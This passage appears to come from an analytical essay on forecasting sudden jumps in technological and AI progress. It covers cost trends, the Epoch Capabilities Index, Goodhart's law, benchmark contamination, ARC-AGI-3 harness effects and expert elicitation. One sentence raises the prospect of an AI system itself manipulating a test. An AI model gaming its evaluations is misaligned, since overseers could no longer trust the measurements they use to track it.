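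But 1 in 40 billion is not a credible probability for anything in technology. It comes from the far tail of a bell curve, where small changes in the assumptions change the probability enormously. Student's t-distribution, which is at least as defensible for a sample of 33 yearly changes, gives about 1 in 9 million. The data for all 53 technologies include only about 1,000 yearly costs, far too few to test either figure.

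### Why ordinary years say little about jumps

AI Impacts' average rate of large robust jumps is 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, Farmer and Lafond's whole data set would contain about one such jump, so finding none would not be surprising.

Rare jumps would also hardly affect the measured scatter. Suppose solar modules had a 0.1% chance each year of a ten-year jump on top of their usual shocks. This would add 0.001 to the yearly variance of 0.0225 and raise K from 0.150 to 0.153. Nobody could detect the difference in 33 years of prices, but the chance of a ten-year jump in the next year would rise from 1 in 40 billion to 1 in 1,000.

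The choice of data also makes jumps less likely to appear. Farmer and Lafond used the available series and dropped 13 of 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement. Most of the series follow the cost of one product, such as polystyrene or a gas turbine. Many of AI Impacts' jumps happened when a new technology replaced an old one on the same measure. For example, aeroplanes replaced ships across the Atlantic, and a series for the cost of ships would not show that jump.

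Farmer and Lafond considered heavy tails. In their simulations, more extreme shocks raised the errors mainly over short periods, whereas the real errors were larger than expected over long periods too, so they concluded that there was little evidence for heavy tails. They also acknowledged that costs sometimes break from their trends and that their data include several such breaks. They claimed that breaks are not large or common enough to ruin ordinary forecasts. That may well be true, but forecasting a jump requires an estimate of how probable those breaks are.

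The scatter is therefore useful for estimating the chance of small leads, and the historical counts for large ones. Ordinary variation alone gives a 9% chance of a two-year lead in solar modules within a year, so adding a small hazard rate for jumps changes the estimate little. For a ten-year lead, nearly all of the probability comes from the hazard rate.

A time trend also assumes that effort will keep growing as it has in the past. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, replaced time with cumulative production. They used experience curves, which assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Across 51 products and technologies, experience curves forecast costs about as well as time trends did, mainly because production had usually grown at a steady rate, which makes the two methods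 equivalent.

A time trend and an experience curve give different forecasts when production surges. If production's growth rate doubles, an experience curve predicts progress at twice the old pace, so an apparent break in the time trend may be an ordinary result of more production. The experience curve's forecast also becomes less certain. With 16 past changes and a five-year horizon, doubling a previously steady growth rate makes the typical forecast error about 31% larger. This assumes that the forecaster knows future production, which is often the harder thing to predict.

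### The size of the next record

Few AI benchmarks have as many years of data as solar modules do. Erdil and Sevilla therefore combined many short data series and forecast the size of the next improvement instead of next year's level. They first studied speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its best-documented categories have 50 or more records each. Their data cover 1,731 records in 25 categories.

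They then applied a similar model to machine learning, using 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. For the improvement that follows record number n, the model is:

log(size of improvement) = α + β × log(n) + ε

For benchmarks, the size of an improvement is the fall in the log-odds of an error. If the error rate is R, its log-odds are log(R ÷ (1 − R)). For speedruns, the size is log(old time ÷ new time). The number α sets the typical size of the first improvement and can differ between benchmarks, β determines how fast later improvements shrink, and ε is a random term that follows a bell curve.

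On the machine-learning benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla estimate an average α of −1.545 and a β of −0.573. A typical first improvement is then about 0.21 in log-odds, enough to cut a 20% error rate to about 17%. A typical tenth improvement is about 0.06, which would cut the same error rate only to about 19%.

To test the model, they held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and tried to predict it. On a measure that penalises large errors heavily, the model's error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for always predicting no improvement. On speedruns, the error fell much less, from 3.33% to 3.20%. A few very large improvements caused most of the speedrun error, and every model they tried predicted them poorly. Predicting no improvement is also a weak baseline, because the test includes only cases where a new record followed.

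The random term is more informative about jumps than the average. Based on its spread, we would expect a tenfold improvement about once in sixty records. Erdil and Sevilla's own, rougher figure is one in fifty. They illustrate it with a benchmark whose first improvement was 1 unit of log-odds. After about 55 improvements, the typical improvement would be 0.135 units, and the chance of another 1-unit improvement would be about 2%.

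About 2% of the model's predictions turned out to be off by a factor of 7.4 or more, which the researchers regard as a successful check. This supports the estimate for moderately large surprises across many benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about a benchmark's 55th improvement, since no benchmark in the data had more than 13.

Erdil and Sevilla did not model breaks in trend, in which a speedrun category suddenly switches from slow to fast progress. Only a few of the 25 categories had such a break, and none appeared to have two, so there were too few cases to test a model of when breaks happen. Their one-in-fifty figure is therefore the chance of an unusually large step within a continuing trend, and it omits the chance that the trend itself will change.

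Erdil and Sevilla rejected one simple explanation of records, that each is the best result so far from a series of random attempts. If attempts came at a constant rate, each record would be harder to beat than the last, and the waits between records would grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. The actual waits were roughly constant or grew slowly. An accelerating rate of attempts could explain this, but they point out that one can make almost any series of records fit by choosing the rate afterwards.

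### The scatter of the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to follow AI progress for longer than one benchmark allows. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it:

expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. Each AI model has one capability, while each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without scores on the same benchmark, provided that other results link their benchmarks.

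The fit uses no release dates, but the best capability still rose almost in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). On the ECI scale, this is roughly 13 points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16. The later figure of 14 is well within that interval.

A single record can give a misleading impression of this trend. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6 on 31 March 2025, and o3 raised it to 147.1 16 days later, which was 47 days earlier than a trend of 14 points a year would imply. But o3 looked early because Gemini 2.5 Pro had come in below the trend. The record before Gemini's was 142.7, set by o1 in December 2024. From o1 to o3 the index rose 4.4 points in four months, slightly less than the trend implies.

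The table lists 13 records by reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026, with 12 steps between them. Seven steps were larger than the average rate implies and five were smaller. In nine of the eleven pairs of consecutive steps, one was larger and the other smaller. Independent steps would alternate that often only about 3% of the time, so shocks in the ECI seem to fade, whereas those in technology costs persist. Errors in the scores could also cause this alternation, because a score that is too high by chance makes the next step look too small.

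The probability of a lead depends heavily on whether shocks persist or fade. If they persist, Farmer and Lafond's basic formula, adapted to uneven gaps between records, gives a K of about 4.6 points for one year. If they fade, the records scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The table shows the chance of being well above the trend one year after the last record, calculated with Student's t-distribution in both cases.

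| Lead after one year | Shocks persist | Shocks fade |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3.5 points (three months) | 28% | 3% |
| At least 7 points (six months) | 12% | 0.07% |
| At least 14 points (one year) | 1.7% | 1 in 500,000 |

Thirteen records are too few to settle which column is right, although the steps alternate between large and small, which favours the second. Even the 12% would mostly represent a gradual lead. For the model question, a single release would have to be 28 points above a line drawn from a recent record. About 50 days after a record, that gap is nearly 16 times the typical miss if shocks persist, and more if they fade.

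The model behind Erdil and Sevilla's figure applies the bell curve to the logarithm of each step, which gives it a much thicker tail. The 12 steps in the ECI range from 0.3 to 6.0 points, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.87. If this spread held and there were about seven records a year, the chance of a step of at least 28 points within three years would be roughly 1%, or 9% with Student's distribution. Applying a bell curve to the steps themselves gives practically zero.

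The 9% is unreliable. The logarithms vary so much mainly because some steps were tiny, such as the 0.3 points that GPT-5 Pro added to the record in October 2025. Tiny steps are no evidence that a 28-point step will happen, which would be almost five times as large as the largest so far. The calculation mostly shows how much the answer depends on the tail shape a forecaster chooses.

### What the method would have made of o1-mini

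The clearest jump in the index came with the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, and it can be used as a test. The table has five earlier records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the score rose by 3.8 points over those fifteen months. A random walk fitted to these records predicts a score of 130.7 for a new record in mid-September, with a typical error of 1.6 points.

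OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, which was 3.7 typical misses above the forecast. Under a bell curve, the chance of a lead this large is about 1 in 9,000. Under Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the trend having only four steps to learn from, it is about 1 in 58. A forecaster using the bell curve would therefore have dismissed the jump as practically impossible rather than unlikely.

Nobody could have made this forecast at the time, since the ECI did not exist and later results have affected the scores. The slope is also uncertain, and a steeper one would make o1-mini less surprising. Even so, the comparison is a strong reason to use the thicker tail when there are few data points. But 1 in 58 is still not a good estimate of the chance of a jump, because most of it reflects ignorance about the scatter. It would shrink as more ordinary records arrived, whether or not a new kind of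 model was coming.

### Finding a break in the trend

A forecaster can also check whether a trend has already broken, since a forecast based on the old slope would then be wrong. Besides the near-doubling of the ECI's growth in April 2024, Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans.

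The date of April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models, but those models could still have caused the acceleration. If the fitted line can bend but cannot have a gap, a sudden rise moves the bend to an earlier date, because the steeper part needs time to reach the new level. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a line that bends in April is about three points above the old trend by mid-September. A three-point jump in September, followed by growth of 15 points a year, would lead to the same later scores.

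A break date by itself therefore can't show whether there was a jump, a change of slope or both. In its comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI could identify both jumps and changes of slope because it fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and allowed a gap between the lines. It also prepared each series in four ways, for example by interpolating between records so that frequent releases did not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

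Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training. The acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

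The ECI and METR's time horizon also overlap too much to count as independent confirmations. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. By their conversion, the growth of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every 3.4 to 5 months. A change that improves models' performance on coding tasks could raise both series at once.

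The slope also depends on the starting point. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best ECI score rose by 11 points a year. Starting from o1-mini gives 15 points a year, and starting from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 gives 18. GPT-5 Pro was a low point relative to the trend, so starting there guarantees a steep line, and the last figure is weak evidence of a fresh acceleration. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for a longer view, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

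Ho and colleagues report that their framework can detect rapid accelerations. How quickly it can detect one also depends on whether shocks persist. Suppose the slope doubled from 14 to 28 points a year after the last of the 13 records, and a forecaster declared an acceleration when the index reached a level it would exceed only 5% of the time under the old trend. The index would typically reach that level after about two months if shocks fade, and after five or six months if they persist.

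An acceleration of 40% is much harder to detect and would take five or six months to find if shocks fade. If they persist, the typical lead would never reach the alarm level, because a slope estimated from 21 months of data is too uncertain to rule out that the true slope had always been 40% steeper. Testing again after every release would also push the false alarm rate well above 5%, unless the alarm level is raised.

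A test of this kind can detect a past jump, but it doesn't give the probability of another. Counting past jumps gives an estimate, but a very imprecise one. The ECI had one jump, of about ten months' progress, in the four and a half years to June 2026. That is a rate of about 0.22 a year, which would give a 49% chance of another jump within three years. But a single event is compatible with yearly rates from 0.006 to 1.2, and so with three-year chances from 2% to 98%. In this case, the index's own history adds very little to the rates from other technologies.

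The latest scores illustrate one more problem. According to Epoch AI's publication list, *Our latest work*, the ECI moved to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates on 4 November 2026. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data, gives the current record as 174.

If that record dates from mid-November, it is about 5 points above a trend line drawn from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June, or four to five months ahead. But Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, whereas Epoch AI's earlier table has 126. The two tables are evidently not on the same scale, so some or all of the apparent lead could come from the recalculation. A forecaster would have to take the June and November scores from the same table before treating the difference as progress.

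## How a measure can create, hide or distort a jump

The apparent lead in the latest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index may come only from a change in how Epoch AI calculates them. Measures can mislead forecasters in other ways too. People collect data on only some things, so the trends with data may be unusual. A measure may stop tracking what it is meant to represent once people try to raise it (Goodhart's law). The same results can also look smooth on one scale and abrupt on another.

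These problems are easy to confuse. Sempere presented his reading of Wikipedia as a protection against Goodhart's law, but he meant that he wanted a prior for all jumps, including those without numerical data. Leaving those jumps out is a selection problem, and it would exist even if nobody had ever tried to raise any of the measures. The difference matters because a forecaster can often correct a biased sample by reweighting it, but reweighting can't repair a measure that no longer tracks what it is meant to measure.

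### Features, performance and value

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by how much of a technology's purpose each one captures. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is desirable but far from the whole purpose. A "performance proxy", such as the cotton ginned per person per day, comes close to the purpose. A "value proxy", such as the real price of books, also takes costs into account. AI Impacts also separated products from technical quantities such as the brightness of light.

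| | Product features | Technical features | Product performance | All other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 16 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 73 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Jumps per trend | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 13 (81%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (33%) | 1 (13%) |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. This ratio of almost seven to one exaggerates the difference, because a few related series contain most of the jumps. The two series for Royal Navy warships contain 17, and four overlapping series for the heights of structures contain at least 20 more. At least one jump occurred in 81% of the product-feature trends and 32% of the others, a ratio of about two and a half to one.

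Grace also reports that none of the three value proxies had a jump, but three is a very small sample. Even if 60% of all value measures had a jump, a sample of three would contain none about 6% of the time. Value measures are also hard to reconstruct (the records for book prices and the cost of explosives, for example, are inconclusive), so AI Impacts could easily have missed a jump.

If the only problem is that the sample contains too many product features, a forecaster can adjust for it. Product features make up 42% of the 38 trends. If they make up only 10% of the measures that matter to the forecaster, adjusting lowers the share of trends with a jump from 53% to 37%, and the number of jumps per trend from 2.3 to 1.1.

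Features could also jump more often because they are parts of a whole. Suppose a gun's usefulness is the geometric mean of five qualities, each of which improves by 2% a year. If an engineer makes one quality ten times better and leaves the others unchanged, that quality moves 116 years ahead of its trend, but usefulness rises by only 58%, or 23 years' progress. Both jumps are real. If the engineer also made another quality ten times worse, usefulness would not change.

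The Paris Gun was close to this last case. It sacrificed payload, accuracy and durability for its 227-year jump in altitude, to 42,300 metres, and its barrel needed frequent replacement. The Germans wanted range rather than altitude, but a shell that travels 75 miles has to go very high.

In perhaps four of the ten events with large robust jumps, overall usefulness did not clearly improve to match. These were the Paris Gun; the Great Eastern, which ran at a loss; the first transatlantic telegraph, which was slow and soon failed; and nuclear weapons, which were not clearly cheaper per unit of explosive power. The George Washington Bridge is a counterexample, since it became the world's busiest bridge for motor vehicles.

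Goodhart's law doesn't explain the table well. If most jumps came from people chasing a measure at the expense of its purpose, jumps should be most common in the measures people chase hardest. Product performance is roughly what engineers are paid to improve, and it had two jumps in six trends, neither large. The gap in the table therefore probably reflects the difference between parts and wholes, an uneven sample, and a few real trade-offs such as the Paris Gun. AI benchmarks are different because developers openly compete on them.

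### Four ways a measure can part from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. Each of the four variants they distinguish can mislead a forecaster looking for jumps.

The regressional variant comes from noise. A high score usually combines ability with luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose ten AI models all have a true ability of 50 points and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 53. If progress normally runs at 3 points a year, this record looks a year ahead of the trend, although ability has not improved. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. If true abilities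 have a standard deviation of 4 points and errors have a standard deviation of 2, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 8 points better than average.

That correction assumes that errors follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough, a higher measurement can go with a lower true value among the top results. Historical records contain extreme errors, because one missing predecessor can create a false jump of a thousand years. If one record in 1,000 is a true century-long jump and one in 100 contains a mistake that looks like one, ten of every eleven apparent jumps are mistakes.

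In the extremal variant, the proxy moves outside the range in which people learned what it meant. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A benchmark has the same problem when scores get close to its maximum. Sarma and colleagues describe MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90%. GPT-3 scored about 43%, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Anyone who followed only this test would have missed a jump after 2023, however large.

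The causal variant occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but an AI system rewarded for length will produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on exercises resembling a benchmark can make the model's score jump without improving its work on unfamiliar problems.

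In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant tell a story, possibly a legend, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Sarma and colleagues report that this version differed substantially from the model Meta released. A forecaster who used the ranking could have mistaken the tuning for progress. An AI system might itself eventually manipulate a test, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned in 2022 that its results could break down if that happened.

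*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the original law wasn't about ordinary noise. Both points are fair. Charles Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse when somebody uses them for control, whereas noise affects even a measure that nobody is trying to raise. The regressional variant, which covers this noise, is still useful to forecasters because every record is the best of many attempts.

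Targeting can also hide the possibility of a jump by making a trend smoother. The semiconductor industry used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, as a planning baseline. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If companies pace their work to a curve, the small scatter around it partly reflects their coordination and is weak evidence of what would happen if one of them stopped following the curve.

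### Benchmarks under pressure

A benchmark's questions can leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. In research that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 could fill in a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test. A survey they cite found substantial overlap between training data and popular benchmarks. Developers also often report scores obtained with non-standard prompts, and outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores. A series that mixes the two kinds of score can show a jump that doesn't reflect any gain in capability.

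A developer's access to the test questions can raise doubts about its result even without evidence of misuse. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's result.

Secret questions do not remove the problem entirely. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker has to find the rule behind a few coloured grids. Every task is different, and official scores come from private tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the next test in the series, describes a way around these protections. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, possibly millions of times. Most of the private tasks will then resemble tasks the model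 has trained on.

The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning record in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model knew ARC's format, but it doesn't show how many points that knowledge added. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation also attributes part of the rise to real advances in reasoning, and nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed.

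A clean test may still measure something other than what its name suggests. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, a model that learned to read the grids better could score much higher on a test of planning without planning any better.

### One result, several sizes of jump

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. Each level is scored by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the model took and squaring the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit. *Schema* (2026) adds that later levels count for more.

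The squaring can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a model completes every level, and the number of actions it needs halves every six months, from eight times the human number to four times, then twice, then the same. Its scores will be about 2%, 6%, 25% and 100%. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because the foundation's testers found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

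ARC Prize announced the test on 25 March 2026, when the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, 121 days later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, after another 41 days.

In percentage points, the first step was 29.66 in 121 days, or about 0.245 a day. At that pace, the next 32.54 points would have taken 133 days. They took 41, so Astra was 92 days ahead of the trend.

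The result is different in log-odds, the scale that Erdil and Sevilla used for error rates. The three scores become −5.29, −0.84 and 0.52. The first step was 4.45 units in 121 days. At that pace, the second step of 1.36 units would have taken 37 days, and Astra arrived four days later than that.

The answer also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. The table compares four of Astra's scores with the trend from March to July. "Max" and "high" are settings for how much a model reasons.

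| Harness and setting | Astra's score | Lead in percentage points | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, max | 62.7% | 92 days | −4 days |
| Standard, high | 54.8% | 60 days | −13 days |
| Provider Adapter, max | 98.6% | 238 days | 97 days |
| Provider Adapter, high | 99.9% | 244 days | 169 days |

The second row may be the fairest comparison with Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize had time to test only at high effort, although the two companies' "high" settings may not be equivalent. The last two rows show a weakness of log-odds. At the top of the scale, a difference of 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, adds 72 days to Astra's lead, and a perfect score would make the lead infinite.

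The result also depends on the starting point. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives a record of 1.5% from about the beginning of June. Measured from then, Astra's lead on the Standard harness at max effort shrinks from 92 days to about 19 in percentage points, and in log-odds Astra falls about 19 days behind. ARC Prize also changed its standard prompt at that time and did not retest six earlier models, because retesting them would have cost an estimated $40,000, so the scores in the series don't all come from quite the same test.

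OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing the harness alone raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead. The gain is 1.40 in log-odds, slightly more than the 1.36 gap between Claude Opus 5 and Astra on the Standard harness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also found a large effect.

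Mixing harnesses therefore creates a spurious jump. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The outlet admits that it had published the same comparison without a warning. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The harness change accounts for 40% of the reported gain in percentage points and 68% of it in log-odds.

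The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and its results make only a weak case for a jump. But it may hide a jump in what OpenAI's models can do under the conditions OpenAI trained them for. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games in July with its reasoning retained. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. The semi-private games seem to be harder, since Sol scored only 7.8% on them with the official harness. Astra's result looks like a large advance, and ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change", but two results are not enough to establish a trend.

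ARC-AGI-3 can hardly show the next jump. In the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that needed only half as many actions as Astra would score almost no higher.

The scale can matter for older technologies too. Grace notes that AI Impacts treated ten trends as linear at some times and exponential at others. All ten had a jump, compared with about half of the 20 trends that kept one shape throughout. Irregular progress probably explains much of this difference, but switching between curves may also have contributed.

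### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about scales in the debate over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared in larger ones, often suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness could come from the metric. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary of the reply, the sharp transitions disappear when researchers score the probability a model gives to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

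For example, suppose a model calculates a sum with a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with the same probability. The whole answer is correct only if all ten digits are.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy per digit rises fairly evenly, while accuracy on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A forecaster who tracked only whole answers would see a jump that tracking digits would have revealed well in advance. But an accountant needs whole answers, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. It is therefore better to forecast the smooth quantity and then convert it into the one that matters.

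Not every abrupt change is the kind of artefact that Schaeffer and his co-authors described. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that making language models larger did little for scores on ARC-AGI-1, and that the latest models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026. Scores rose when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, so the jump came from a new method.

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on new games. Its designers found a "binary-like" pattern, in which a leading model either fails to grasp a game or grasps it and plays efficiently. They had expected AI systems to solve the games but waste many more actions than people. The pattern suggests that understanding a single game may have a real threshold. The threshold presumably differs from game to game, so the average over many games can still rise smoothly.

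### Remedies and their limits

Using several measures reduces the effect of noise and of targeting any one measure. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining many imperfect signals instead of searching for a definitive one. But more measures mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a false jump, the chance that at least one will is 40%. If a forecaster names three measures in advance and requires a jump on at least two, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.7%, although a jump confined to a single skill may then go unnoticed. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, and they may not be. For example, a harness that discards a model's reasoning could lower its scores on several tests at once.

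Tracking the narrower trends within a broad one also helps, as with rockets before the first intercontinental missile. Grace suggests that the metal pellets fired into space in 1957 might likewise have been less surprising to someone tracking only liquid-fuel rockets.

Unpublished questions make memorisation harder. Besides its 25 public games, ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private ones for competitions. The designers also tried to make the games differ, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. However, a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the games during testing, so outsiders have to trust it not to use them. Replacing the questions regularly reduces this risk, but a change in difficulty could then look like a change in ability. To separate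 the two, testers need to run some models on both the old and the new questions, which can be expensive. A single official run of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

A forecaster can also fix the scale in advance, along with the harness, the effort setting and the starting point of the trend. This would have prevented anyone from choosing among the four rows of the Astra table after seeing them, but it does not guarantee a good choice. Someone who had chosen percentage points on the Standard harness in March would have recorded a lead of three months, while someone who had chosen log-odds would have recorded none. As with competing curves, the forecaster can require a jump on both scales. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results for both harnesses, which at least makes consistent comparisons possible.

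Real-world outcomes, such as the time people save at work, are closest to what most people care about and hardest to game. In a randomised trial by METR, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, despite the tools' strong benchmark results. But outcomes respond slowly to new technology. Electricity took decades to raise measured productivity, because factories first had to reorganise around it. A jump in AI ability could therefore appear as a gradual rise in economic data, and a government that waited for those data would lose most of its warning time.

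### Does judgement escape the problem?

A person who reads about a technology can notice things that a data series leaves out. Few readers of the Paris Gun's history would call it two centuries of progress in artillery. Judges can also use evidence that nobody has quantified. ARC Prize's staff examined recordings of Astra's games and saw it invent a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. They had seen similar behaviour in other models, but Astra's notes stood out for their precision. Such evidence can help judges assess whether a high score reflects real understanding, which they can't tell from the score alone.

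However, judges have usually seen a case's famous numbers before they assess it. ARC Prize's staff knew Astra's scores when they described its play, and readers of the news in September had seen "99.9% against 7.8%" before they could form their own view. History books have the same problem, because writers tend to remember records. Someone who judges a technology from its encyclopaedia article is relying on a selection of measurements that other people found striking, with some of the figures left out.

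First-hand experience can also mislead. The programmers in METR's trial used AI tools on real work and believed the tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down.

Expert judgement therefore doesn't require data, but well-known data still influence it. If an expert's opinion rests mainly on a published score, a forecaster who uses both counts the same evidence twice. To reduce this overlap, the forecaster could give experts recordings of several models' work, without names, dates or scores, and ask them to rank the models and estimate the gaps between them. If the experts estimated a large gap between models, that would be separate evidence of a jump, though only for the kinds of work in the recordings.

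## Obtaining a probability from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from people with relevant knowledge. The model question about the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is whether any model released from 2027 to 2029 will be at least two years, or 28 points, ahead of the trend. If an analyst emailed this question to ten AI researchers and averaged their replies, she wouldn't know whether all ten had the same event in mind, or whether any of them had thought about it for more than a minute. Most of the steps in expert elicitation exist to deal with problems like these.

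### The procedure in order

The analyst first chooses people with different kinds of knowledge. For the ECI question, she might want someone who trains AI models, someone who knows how benchmarks work, someone who has studied past jumps, and an experienced forecaster with no stake in AI. She doesn't need many experts. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, cite recommendations that range from three to twelve. Recruiting even that many can be slow. Of the 27 cancer specialists and urologists they invited, six completed the exercise, and the median interview took place 98 days after the invitation.

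The absence of certain experts from a survey can matter more than the number who take part. AI Impacts regularly surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than before. Those researchers would be the first to hear of a new method that could cause a jump, though they may not be free to discuss it.

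Next, the analyst defines the event and tests the definition. AI Impacts asks test respondents to explain aloud what they think each question means as they take its survey, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. For the ECI question, this could reveal that someone reads "two years ahead of the trend" as "two years from now".

She then trains the experts with questions whose answers she knows and they don't, such as the size of past improvements on a benchmark they haven't followed. For each question, they give a range that they are 90% confident contains the answer. Many people find that far fewer than 90% of the answers fall inside their ranges, and they can widen them before the real questions.

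For the real questions, she asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the expert gives a range of probabilities, for instance 0.5% to 10% with a best guess of 2%.

Each expert writes down their reasons before hearing anyone else's. The group then compares answers and reasons, and everyone may revise. Discussion helps if one expert knows something the others don't, or if two have understood the question differently. It does harm if people defer to the most senior person, so many analysts collect the revised answers privately. Finally, the analyst combines the answers.

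### Where the main protocols differ

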